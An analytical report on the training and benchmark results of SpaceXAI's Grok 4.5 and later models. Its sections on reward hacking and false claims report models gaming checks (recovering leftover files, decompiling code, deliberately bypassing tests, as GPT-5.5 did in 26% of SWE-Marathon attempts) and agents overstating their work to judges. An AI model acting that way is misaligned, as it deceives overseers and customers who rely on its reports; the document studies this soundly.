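| Reviewing a contract | The review lists the clauses that experts had marked beforehand | Whether a clause is acceptable for this client |
| Legal research | The cited cases exist and the quotations are accurate | Whether the cases support the argument |

The banking test in SpaceXAI's model card for Grok 4.5 can be graded automatically. An agent deals with a customer and changes records in a database, and the grader checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, without judging how well the agent wrote. Work such as a lawyer's memo has no final state to check, so testers usually have experts write a list of criteria and then mark each one as met or not. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), Harvey's legal benchmark works this way, and the work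 passes only if it meets every criterion. Another method is to compare two pieces of work and pick the better one.

Developers can use the same methods to set rewards during training, with a model as the judge. A judge model is cheap enough to grade hundreds of thousands of attempts, which no law firm could do. But the quality of its grades is limited by what it has learned about the subject. If it hasn't learned a rule of tax law, for example, it can't penalise a memo for getting that rule wrong.

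Neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI has said that it trained Grok 4.5 on finance or legal tasks. Cursor wrote that the training environments covered software engineering and "broader knowledge work". It did not list finance or law, although it recommended the model for both in the same post. SpaceXAI's phrase, "other technical work", is even less specific. These descriptions, like those of the training data, are too broad for a bank or law firm to tell whether the model was trained on work like theirs.

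### How a model can exploit a weak check

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, which may not be what the developers wanted. A model can earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the check on a spreadsheet is that the balance sheet balances, a model can pass with incorrect accounts by adding a line called "other assets" and entering the missing amount.

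Cursor reported two cases from the training of Composer 2.5 in which the model found a way around a machine-made task. In one, the agent that removed a function had left behind a file of stored results from a tool that checks Python code. The model worked out the file's format and recovered the function's signature, which gives its name and inputs. In the other, the model decompiled Java bytecode, turning a finished program back into readable code, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Both cases were a problem for training because the model practiced finding leftovers when the task was meant to teach it to write the feature.

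Cursor found these cases by using agents to monitor the training, and those agents would have missed any trick they did not recognise. SpaceXAI has had to deal with reward hacking too. According to the Grok 4.5 model card, the company's internal test of how well a model can help its engineers includes diagnosing reward hacking in training runs.

An agent graded by a judge model can most easily exploit the judge's trust. If the judge reads the agent's report but doesn't open its files, an agent that writes "I checked all the figures" may earn a better grade than one that admits it ran out of time. SpaceXAI tests for false claims by comparing what an agent says it did with the actual state of its workspace. On this in-house test, Grok 4.5's claims were fully true 84% of the time, against 59% for Opus 4.8. Judges and customers still have good reason to check the work itself, since Grok 4.5's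 claims were not fully true the other 16% of the time.

### Attempts that last for hours

SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.5's attempts in training "can run for many hours", but did not say how many of them did. Attempts that long make the simplest kind of training inefficient, because the software waits for a whole batch of attempts to finish before it updates the weights and starts the next batch. If eight machines each ran one attempt, and seven finished in an hour while the eighth took ten, the machines would be tied up for a total of 80 hours but work for only 17, leaving them idle for almost four-fifths of the time. At ten hours a batch, six weeks of training would also allow only about 100 updates.

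Asynchronous training avoids waiting for long attempts to finish. Some machines continuously produce attempts while others update the model's weights from completed ones. SpaceXAI called its system "highly asynchronous" and wrote that learning continued across tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, while the long attempts ran.

The drawback is that the model learns from attempts made by older versions of itself. If the weights change every ten minutes, an attempt that takes ten hours starts about 60 versions before it finishes. The basic update rule is designed for attempts made by the current model. Training on an old attempt may penalise a mistake that the model no longer makes, or reward a step that worked only in combination with behaviour it has since lost. Researchers call such attempts "off-policy", and too many of them can make training unstable.

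For Composer 2, the Cursor Research Team reduced the problem by sending new weights to the machines after every training step and letting them switch to those weights in the middle of an attempt. The later part of a long attempt then comes from a newer model, but the early part still comes from an old one. Each update changes the weights so little that the changes to a model with a trillion weights compress to a few gigabytes, so there is little data to send.

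Cursor also dealt with a subtler mismatch between the machines that run Composer 2 and the machines that train it. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many parts, the "experts", for each token. Tiny rounding differences can lead the two sets of machines to use different experts for the same token. Part of the update would then go to experts that had no role in the attempt. To prevent this, Cursor recorded which experts were used during the attempt and reused most of those choices in training. Grok 4.5 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so its developers had to deal with the same mismatch in some way.

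### What Cursor had learned from Composer

Asynchronous training keeps the machines busy, but a single grade for the whole attempt doesn't show which of the model's several hundred actions decided the result. For example, a model that calls a tool that does not exist gets an error message, recovers and may still finish the task. The mistake hardly affects its grade, so the model will probably make it again.

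For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point where the model makes a mistake. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software inserts a short hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool. For that turn only, the software then trains the model to act without the hint more as it does with it. The grade for the whole attempt still counts.

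A long attempt can also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Composer 2 handles this by summarizing its work so far and continuing from the summary. In training, the final grade applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so if a summary drops an important detail and the attempt then fails, the model becomes less likely to write summaries like it. The team found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking for a summary with a separate prompt.

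To discourage waste, the team subtracted a penalty for effort from the grade:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x measures effort by combining the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, while k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises with effort, but more and more slowly. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, an effort of 3 brings a penalty of 2 points and an effort of 99 brings 18, so 33 times the effort brings only nine times the penalty. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly but still lets it work for hours on hard ones. SpaceXAI wrote that it focused on "per-token intelligence" in training Grok 4.5, which suggests some reward for brevity, but it did not give a formula.

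Small penalties like this one affect the comparison within a group. Many developers divide each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's scores are. The Composer 2 team left out that step. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, but one is slightly long-winded and scores 0.99 where the others score 1. After the division, its result is about -2.6, the same as a failure would get in a group with seven successes, so training would discourage a few extra words as strongly as a broken program.

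The published results are good evidence that the full training method works for coding. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by training it further on code and then applying reinforcement learning. The score rose from 36.0% to 61.3% on CursorBench and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work in a terminal. The gain was larger on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, which closely resembles the training. Both the average score and the best of several attempts improved, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, though some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach.

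The companies haven't published such before-and-after scores for Grok 4.5 or said which of these techniques they reused. Cursor wrote in May that it and SpaceXAI were combining their "data and training techniques" on a much larger model, with ten times the total computing power. That model was most likely Grok 4.5. The ideas could carry over easily, but the software probably could not, because Composer 2 and the Grok models of the time were trained with different programs.

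Grok 4.5 was also trained on a broader range of work than Composer. Cursor's Federico Cassano had argued that a model's weights have a finite capacity and that it is better to devote all of it to software engineering, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A bigger model has more capacity, which may be why Cursor was willing to broaden the training.

### What changed in Grok 4.6 and 4.7

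| Model | Base model | What the companies disclosed about the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, March | Kimi K2.5, 1.04 trillion parameters | Coding only, with a detailed technical report |
| Composer 2.5, May | The same | 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and hints at the point of a mistake |
| Grok 4.5, July | New, about 1.5 trillion parameters | Hundreds of thousands of tasks in software and other work |
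| Grok 4.6, August | The same as Grok 4.5 | More supplemental training, and examples written by Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7, September | New, 2.1 trillion parameters according to Musk | A longer run on harder tasks, many of which take hours |

For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI kept the same base model and gave it longer supplemental training, with engineering texts and material written by other models. Grok 4.5 models then produced worked examples in science, software and office work for the supervised stage, and other models screened out the faulty ones. Models can quickly produce examples of long tasks that people would need hours to write, but the new model can also learn the older one's faults if the screening misses them.

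SpaceXAI was more specific about Grok 4.6's reinforcement learning than about Grok 4.5's. It listed knowledge work, general coding, and specialised environments for web development, computer-aided design, and kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the small programs that run on AI chips. The list again omits law and finance.

Before the release, Musk said Grok 4.7's larger base model had 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. SpaceXAI also gave the model more practice on tasks that take hours and used a harder mix of tasks. It says the model is now better at checking its own work and managing long contexts. Because the base model and the later training changed at the same time, we can't tell how much of any improvement came from practice on long tasks.

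SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.7 to work in Grok Bot, a harness that splits a complex job among several agents. The agents work in parallel and check each other's output (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Dividing the work is another way to handle a long task, because each agent has less to do and a second agent may catch an error before the rest build on it.

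The next version, Grok 4.8, had entered reinforcement learning by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Musk said that one reason for the delay was that the company had replaced JAX and SGLang, the existing programs it used to train and run its models, with its own systems in C and C++. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that the rewrite took six to eight months and that several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing in early December.

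## How well does it handle long software projects?

SpaceXAI's best evidence that Grok 4.5 can handle long software projects is the model's result on a benchmark called SWE-Marathon. Grok 4.5 ranked first on it in July 2026, although it failed 71% of its attempts.

### Weeks of work in a few hours

For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 projects that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. In eight, the agent rebuilds existing software, for example by rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in the programming language Rust. In five, it builds a working copy of a product such as Slack or Excel. The other seven are machine-learning and optimisation problems. The agent has 2 to 10 hours, depending on the project, and the testers don't tell it the limit.

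An attempt succeeds only if the finished software passes every required check, including some the agent never sees. The Kubernetes rewrite must pass all of its roughly 3,600 tests. For the Slack copy, a second agent also tests the program in a browser. In one attempt the server passed its tests, but new users could not get past the registration window, so the attempt failed.

SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 succeeded in 29% of attempts, more than any other frontier model tested. In the same tests, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 26% and Fable 5, a more expensive Anthropic model, in 24%. The older Opus 4.7 succeeded in 16% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 12%.

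That is true of the ranking, but a three-point lead is well within chance. The benchmark's standard procedure is five attempts at each of the 20 tasks, or 100 per model. SpaceXAI did not state how many attempts it used, but all its scores are whole percentages, as 100 attempts would give. The lead over Opus 4.8 is then 29 successes against 26. The standard error of a score p from n attempts, a measure of how much it would vary if the test were repeated, is

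√(p(1−p)/n)

This gives standard errors of about 4.5 points for Grok 4.5 and 4.4 for Opus 4.8. The standard error of the difference between them is √(4.5² + 4.4²), or 6.3 points, which is twice the lead. Two equally good models would differ by three points or more in about two comparisons out of three. A lead would need to be about 12 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Grok 4.5's leads over Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are significant, but its lead over Fable 5 is not.

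This calculation treats the 100 attempts as independent, but they aren't quite, because they cover only 20 different tasks. A model that reliably solved one more task than its rival would lead by five points, so a different choice of tasks could easily reverse the order at the top. Desai and colleagues warn that one or two attempts per task are too few to detect small differences in work of this length. The fairest reading is that Grok 4.5 tied with Anthropic's two best models.

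SpaceXAI did not publish how Grok 4.5 failed. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures by earlier models. In 42% of them the agent submitted software that did not work, in 31% it ran out of time, and in 15% it tried to cheat the checks. Nearly all the failures showed signs that the agent could have found the fault before submitting if it had tested its work better. Agents also tended to get stuck repeating themselves, and one ran the same command 877 times in a row. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, the attempts with the least repetition succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 3% for those with the most.

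GPT-5.5 cheated in 26% of its attempts by submitting work that included a deliberate way around the checks, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. The checks caught every case the auditors identified, so none of this cheating raised a score, but a customer's own tests may catch less of it. The paper predates Grok 4.5, so it gives no cheating rate for that model.

### Twenty hours for one task

FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal, allows an agent up to 20 hours per task. It had 17 tasks in the spring of 2026, before Grok 4.5 came out. Agents worked for an average of 11 hours and failed almost all the tasks, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. Prime Intellect, an AI company, helped design a task in which the agent speeds up part of an IBM language model that human engineers had already optimised. Only two attempts came close to the speed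 of the hidden reference solution. Most agents understood the code but couldn't make all of it faster without changing its numerical results.

With so few complete solutions to count, SpaceXAI reported dominance, which it describes as a model's win rate against a random baseline across the tasks. Fable 5 scored 89% and Grok 4.5 came second with 78%, followed by Opus 4.8 (73%), the Chinese model GLM 5.2 (72%) and GPT-5.5 (70%). Fable 5's 11-point lead over Grok 4.5 is larger than Grok 4.5's 8-point lead over GPT-5.5 in last place. Dominance differs from the share of tasks completed because the grading gives partial credit. A model can score high without finishing any task if its partial solutions beat the alternatives.

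The difference between partial and complete work is even clearer on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a program that behaves the same way as a compiled one, using the compiled program and its documentation but not the original code. Grok 4.5's programs passed 57.2% of the tests, about the same as Opus 4.8's (57.1%) and slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's (60.2%). But no model that SpaceXAI listed fully reproduced more than 0.5% of the programs, so someone who needs a drop-in replacement would almost always have to find and fix the remaining faults.

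### Shorter tasks in existing software

Most of the other coding tests involve smaller jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature to an existing project. The table includes the longer tests for comparison.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 29% | 26% | 24% | 12% |
| FrontierSWE (dominance) | 78% | 73% | 89% | 70% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 69.2% | 80.4% | 58.6% |
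| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 78.0% | 84.4% | – | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| APEX-SWE | 51.2% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53% | 59% | 70% | 67% |

These figures come from SpaceXAI's revised model card. Fable 5 beat Grok 4.5 on every test in the table that has scores for both models, except SWE-Marathon.

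*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 software projects. Many require changes to several files and could take a professional hours or days. The models Deng and Da tested in 2025 all scored below 45%, so Grok 4.5's 64.7% shows how fast the field had moved. Grok 4.5 still trailed Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points and Fable 5 by nearly 16. If SpaceXAI used the public set, which has 731 tasks according to Scale Labs, the benchmark's maker, chance could explain a gap of up to about five points, slightly more than Opus 4.8's lead but far less than Fable 5's.

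Grok 4.5 was level with the best models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on programming, data and system administration tasks in a terminal. Its score differed from those of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by less than the value of one of the test's 89 tasks, about 1.1 points. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build but took the other models' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. The test is also a poor guide to long projects, because top agents finish most of its tasks within an hour, according to Desai and colleagues.

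APEX-SWE is stronger evidence because an outside company, Mercor, ran it. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* puts Grok 4.5 second to Fable 5, with an average score of 51.2% and a margin of error of 6 points. On integration tasks, in which the agent connects several services into a working system, Grok 4.5 scored 65.0%, the highest Mercor had recorded for any model. On observability tasks, in which the agent uses logs and other records to work out why a running system has failed, it scored 37.3% and ranked third. A company might therefore trust it sooner to build a new connection between two systems than to diagnose an outage.

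### Why the DeepSWE scores can't isolate the harness

DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the solutions in training, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks. Grok 4.5 scored nine points lower on version 1.1 of the benchmark than on version 1.0, while Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 each scored three or four points higher. Each score is based on several hundred attempts, so chance alone would not usually produce a nine-point drop.

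The most obvious possible cause is the move from the developers' own harnesses to mini-swe-agent. Cursor trained Composer 2 with close copies of its own product's tools. If Grok 4.5's developers did something similar, the model could well do worse with tools it wasn't trained with.

But Datacurve also changed the test. It kept the same 113 tasks but updated the agents' working environments and the grading, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. In version 1.1, the agent must commit its work, or record the changes in the project's version history. The grader then applies only those changes to a clean copy of the project, according to Harbor, a site that hosts the benchmark. An agent would therefore fail if it fixed a bug but left part of the fix uncommitted, or if the fix relied on a package it had installed only on its own machine.

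| Grok 4.5 | Developer's harness | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 62% | – |
| Version 1.1 | – | 53% |

To separate the effect of the new harness from that of the new version, we would need one of the missing scores, and SpaceXAI published neither in the model card. The rivals are an imperfect control group because they also switched harness and version at the same time. We could infer from their scores that the new version made the test about three points easier, and that the change of harness therefore lowered Grok 4.5's score by about 12 points, but only if we assume that the new version affected all the models equally and that leaving their own harnesses didn't lower the rivals' scores.

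The score in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own harness, seems reliable. Artificial Analysis, which produced the 62%, tested Grok 4.5 in Grok Build again in August and got 60%. Customers who use Grok Build can expect roughly that result on similar tasks. Those who plan to run the model in their own software have more reason to expect the lower score from outside Grok Build, so it makes sense to test it there before committing to it.

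### What a task costs

SpaceXAI claims that Grok 4.5 is efficient because its tokens are cheap and it needs fewer of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 used 4.2 times as many output tokens at 4.2 times the price, so its output cost about 17 times as much per task ($1.68 against 10 cents for Grok 4.5). Opus 4.8 also solved more tasks, but the gap in output cost per solved task was nearly as large ($2.42 against 15 cents).

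This comparison favors Grok 4.5 in one respect, because SpaceXAI ran Opus 4.8 at "max", its most thorough setting. A lower setting would have used fewer tokens but would probably have been less accurate. More importantly, output is a very small part of long agentic work. Desai and colleagues found that only about 0.5% of the tokens in their attempts were model output. Almost all the rest was the history that the harness sends back at every step.

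The median attempt on SWE-Marathon used 7.6 million tokens. If 0.5% of those were output, the output would cost 23 cents at Grok 4.5's basic price. The input would cost $2.27 if all of it qualified for the discount on repeated text, and $15.12 if none of it did. So on long projects, the number of steps an agent takes affects the cost more than how much it writes. SpaceXAI also claimed that Grok 4.5 solves tasks in under half as many steps as comparable models, which could save far more money than shorter output.

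Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the harness resends the whole history each time. A job of 100 steps then needs about 10.1 million input tokens, while a job of 50 steps needs about 2.6 million, so halving the steps cuts the input by about three-quarters. Artificial Analysis later saw almost exactly this pattern in a test of office work, where Grok 4.6 took about half as many turns as Anthropic's Opus 5 and used a quarter of the input.

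An independent test confirms that Grok 4.5 was cheap, though less so than SpaceXAI's figures for output suggest. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gives it 76 points on the firm's Coding Agent Index, which then averaged DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of answering questions about existing code. GPT-5.5 scored about the same and Fable 5 scored one point higher, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026).

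| Model and harness | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | $2.49 | 1.9 million | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $5.07 | 6.2 million | $0.82 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | $11.80 | 7.2 million | $1.64 |

The last column divides cost by tokens. GPT-5.5 had higher list prices than Grok 4.5 but cost less per token in practice, probably because more of its input was repeated text billed at a discount. Grok 4.5 cost less per task only because it used less than a third as many tokens.

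Some of that saving may come from Grok Build rather than the model. Desai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same long projects in two harnesses, and its median use was 0.4 million tokens in one and 4.8 million in the other. Grok 4.5 may therefore cost a very different amount in another harness. In one developer's own test, described in AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), for example, it cost about $5.10 a run, the second-highest among the models in the top tier.

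### Claims about work the model did not do

An agent that has worked for hours usually ends with a report on what it did, and the customer may read only that. SpaceXAI has an in-house test of such reports called FalseClaimBench, on which Grok 4.5 scored 84%, Opus 4.8 59% and GLM 5.2 38%.

The test measures something that matters a lot in long projects, and few developers publish a figure for it. But SpaceXAI designed, ran and graded the test itself, and has not disclosed the tasks, how many there were or which harness it used. We can't tell whether the tasks resembled those in Grok 4.5's training, which would give it an advantage over the other models.

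Even 84% is low for a project that depends on many such reports. If an agent reports on ten pieces of work, and each report has an independent 84% chance of being fully true, the chance that all ten are fully true is only 17%. A false report early in the project can also do more damage than one at the end, because later work builds on it. Checking each stage with tests the agent did not write is therefore safer than relying on its account of the whole job.

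The first version of the model card, dated 14 July, also included a FalseClaimBench score of 65% for GPT-5.5, the closest competitor. SpaceXAI left that score out of the 20 July revision without giving a reason, which made Grok 4.5's lead look like 25 points instead of 19.

### What SpaceXAI corrected in the model card

SpaceXAI changed several other coding results in the revision. None of Grok 4.5's own scores in the coding section changed.

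| Test | SpaceXAI, 14 July | SpaceXAI, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Fable 5 | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, Opus 4.8 | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, the 44% score | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA, GLM 5.2 | 72% | 74% |
| FalseClaimBench, GPT-5.5 | 65% | Omitted |

The most important correction, to Fable 5's APEX-SWE score, reduced its lead over Grok 4.5 from 14.3 points to 3.6, which is within Mercor's margin of error. Readers of the first version would wrongly conclude that Grok 4.5 was far behind on this test. The wrong label on DeepSWE 1.1 presented the 44% scored by another company's model as the score of Grok 4.5's predecessor, which made Grok 4.5 look nine points better than the older model. SpaceXAI's launch post had already attributed that score to GLM 5.2, so the company made the mistake when preparing the card.

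In the revision, SpaceXAI also added FrontierSWE results and several rivals' scores. Not all of the additions favour Grok 4.5. It had been alone in first place on SWE-Atlas-QnA with 84%, but it now ties with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI also changed Fable 5's label to "max, with fallback" in many places. Artificial Analysis uses "fallback" to mean that the agent switches to another model, often a weaker one, after a refusal on safety grounds, so some of Fable 5's scores may include work by a different model.

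### Where the tests and later models stand in late 2026

By autumn, the July versions of several tests had become too easy or had fallen out of use. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in August, and in September Artificial Analysis replaced that version with 66 harder tasks. The highest score listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is 79.0%, which Meta reported in October for its own model, Muse Wonder. Grok 4.5 scored 26 points lower. SWE-Bench Pro has become less useful for comparing the newest models because, as of September, Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models had no score on it, according to Morph, which sells coding tools.

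The second version of FrontierSWE came out in September and has 34 tasks. Its testers run every model in the same harness, give it five attempts at each task and report its average score from 0 to 100%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. This removes differences between harnesses, and the average is easier to interpret than dominance. Because of these changes, Grok 4.5's 78% can't be compared with scores on the new leaderboard.

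The Coding Agent Index has changed too, which makes Grok 4.5 look as if it got worse. Its score fell from 76 in July to 64 in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build*, mainly because SWE-Atlas-QnA is now graded more strictly. Each question has about ten criteria, and an answer now has to meet all of them to count. Grok 4.5 scored 48% under the new rule, while SpaceXAI's card lists 84%, which appears to be from the old one. The test is one of three with equal weight, so a 36-point drop lowers the index by 12 points, the full difference between July and August.

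| Version of the index | Grok | Rivals on the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| July | Grok 4.5: 76, $2.49 a task | Fable 5: 77, $11.80 |
| August | Grok 4.5: 64, $2.44 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 65, $6.42; Claude Opus 5: 68 |
| November | Grok 4.7: 42, $15.35 | Claude Fable 5.2: 58, $15.47 |

Scores and costs are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tests changed. In August, Grok 4.5 was still close to newer rivals. Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとGrok Build* shows it tied with Claude Opus 5 at 60% on DeepSWE, five points behind on Terminal-Bench and seven points behind on SWE-Atlas-QnA.

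The November tests are harder. One of them, FrontierCode, grades changes to real software projects by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Grok 4.7 scored 30 on it and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*. The gap was wider on the newest Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.7 scored 32 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64, but Grok 4.7 led by a point on questions about code.

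Grok 4.7 has also lost the cost advantage that Grok 4.5 had in coding, at least at the "xhigh" setting that Artificial Analysis used. In July, Grok 4.5 cost about a fifth as much per task as Claude Fable 5 and scored nearly the same. In November, Grok 4.7 cost only 12 cents less per task than Fable 5.2 and scored 16 points lower.

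## How does it do in science and in engineering beyond software?

SpaceXAI's launch page says that Grok 4.5 "excels at real engineering tasks". All four charts published with that claim show software tests, so they do not show how well the model designs circuit boards or machine parts. The page's closest example to science is a browser animation of the solar system that the model built from one prompt. SpaceXAI did not say whether anyone had checked the orbits.

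SpaceXAI left physical engineering out of the first model card too. It added a section on the subject, with three tests, in the revision of 20 July, twelve days after the launch. The tests measure the quality of the designs a model produces on a computer. SpaceXAI describes them as measuring how effectively models "accelerate physical-world engineering workflows", but measuring that would require timing engineers working with and without the model.

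### Circuits, 3D objects and machine parts

In EEBench, a model designs circuits and other hardware, and the grader checks whether the design is physically correct and does its job. The test comes from atopile, which makes software for designing circuit boards as code. The grader uses atopile's own tools, which can simulate a circuit and check whether its parts stay within their permitted voltages and temperatures. But the checks cover only what atopile's developers managed to turn into rules, and electronics engineers rely heavily on experience that nobody has written down.

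SpaceXAI took its EEBench results from the public leaderboard but plotted them on a chart without printing the scores. The chart's scale stops at 60%, so none of the six models shown, including Grok 4.5, can have scored higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out later in 2026, scored 69.3%, with a margin of error of 10 points. Grok 4.5 is therefore probably behind the best models of late 2026 on this test, though we can't say by how much.

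For the other two tests, SpaceXAI did print scores:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCodeBench | 49.8% | 47.0% | 43.7% | 39.2% | – |
| CAD-Bench | 88.1% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 86.9% | 84.9% |

Most people would not call the task in *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) engineering. Models write scripts that build objects in Blender, a 3D modelling program, from either a description or reference pictures. The 212 kinds of object include crabs, dragonflies, furniture and kitchenware. The grader first runs the script to check whether it produces a shape, then compares that shape with a reference object by geometry and by appearance from four angles.

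Gao and colleagues tested 12 models, and most failures came from scripts that misused Blender's commands. Scripts that did run often produced objects with floating or disconnected parts. The automatic comparison of pictures ranked the models much as people did in about 3,100 votes, with a correlation of 0.96. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a chair looks like a chair, but the test does not check whether the chair would hold a person's weight.

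SpaceXAI calls its 3DCodeBench score a "reward" and does not explain how it combines the two parts of the grading. One method in the paper gives a script zero if it fails to run and otherwise scores it by resemblance. By that method, a model whose scripts run 60% of the time, with an average resemblance of 83%, would score 49.8%, the same as a model whose scripts run 83% of the time with an average resemblance of 60%. A designer could ask the first model again when a script fails, but would have to repair much of the second model's work by hand.

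Grok 4.5's 2.8-point lead over Opus 4.8 is also small. If SpaceXAI ran each of the 212 objects once, the standard error of a score near 50% could be as high as 3.4 points. SpaceXAI left OpenAI's and Google's models out of this comparison, although Gao and colleagues had tested several of them.

CAD-Bench, short for Parametric CAD Bench, is closer to mechanical engineering. The AI model must turn a plain-language description into an editable CAD model in FreeCAD, a computer-aided design program, according to hodgesj's *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*. In a parametric model, the dimensions are stored values, so an engineer can change the diameter of a hole and the program will redraw the part.

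Grok 4.5 finished within half a point of the leader, Fable 5, but all five models are within four points of each other, so the test barely separates them. The choice of harness could easily make a bigger difference than the choice of model. A Hacker News commenter discussing the test reported that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were about equal when both ran in mini-swe-agent, and that GPT-5.5 did better only in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. SpaceXAI does not state which harnesses produced the scores in its card.

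SpaceXAI also does not explain what earns the "reward" on CAD-Bench. If the grader gives partial credit, 88% could mean that most parts were nearly right. That would be good enough for a first draft, but a bracket with one hole in the wrong place may be useless until someone finds the mistake.

### Biology tests with no other model for comparison

SpaceXAI's results for laboratory and research skills all come from biology. Grok 4.5 scored 93.8% on BixBench, a multiple-choice test of computational biology in which the model can use analysis tools. It scored 87.0% on ProtocolQA, in which the model reads a laboratory procedure and has to name the most important mistake in its own words. On the practical multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, which cover everyday skills such as working with DNA sequences and planning how to clone a gene, it scored 71.1%.

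SpaceXAI published no other model's scores on these three tests, not even Grok 4.3's, so readers can't tell whether 93.8% is exceptional or typical of leading models. The multiple-choice format also makes the scores harder to interpret, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many options each question had, but if there were four, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70%, close to Grok 4.5's score on LAB-Bench.

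The ProtocolQA and BixBench results are good evidence of competence in biology, but not of the "broad scientific competence" that SpaceXAI wrote they signal. The card contains no test of physics or mathematics, although the company listed science and mathematics in the training data. The benchmark questions also have known answers, whereas scientists spend much of their time deciding what to ask and whether to believe an odd result.

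According to the revised card, SpaceXAI ran these tests with the model's safeguards switched off. Customers use the model with them on, so it may refuse some biology requests that it could otherwise handle. The safeguards would probably have little effect on the BixBench score, since SpaceXAI describes the benchmark's questions as harmless.

### Physics, scientific code and exam questions

Artificial Analysis has tested Grok 4.5 on a wider range of science, and its scores vary enormously.

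| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 93.1% |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 55.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many fields | 42.7% |
| MLCR-AA | Answer questions that require reasoning over long medical material | 16.1% |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 15.4% |

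Grok 4.5 does very well on GPQA Diamond, which resembles a university exam, but badly on CritPt, which resembles research. It scored 15.4% on CritPt, or about 11 of the 70 problems. Each answer must be a number, a formula or a working Python function, so a plausible explanation gets no credit. A physicist could use the model to recall and explain standard material, but it would probably fail most problems as hard as those in CritPt.

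Grok 4.5's 15.4% would have been a good result in early 2026, when GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 11.6%, and several models solved nothing. But when the second version of CritPt came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 problems in all five of their attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so each must have scored at least 43% on the full set. The comparison is rough because the version changed, but Grok 4.5 looks far behind. Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 problems out of its main index because they no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

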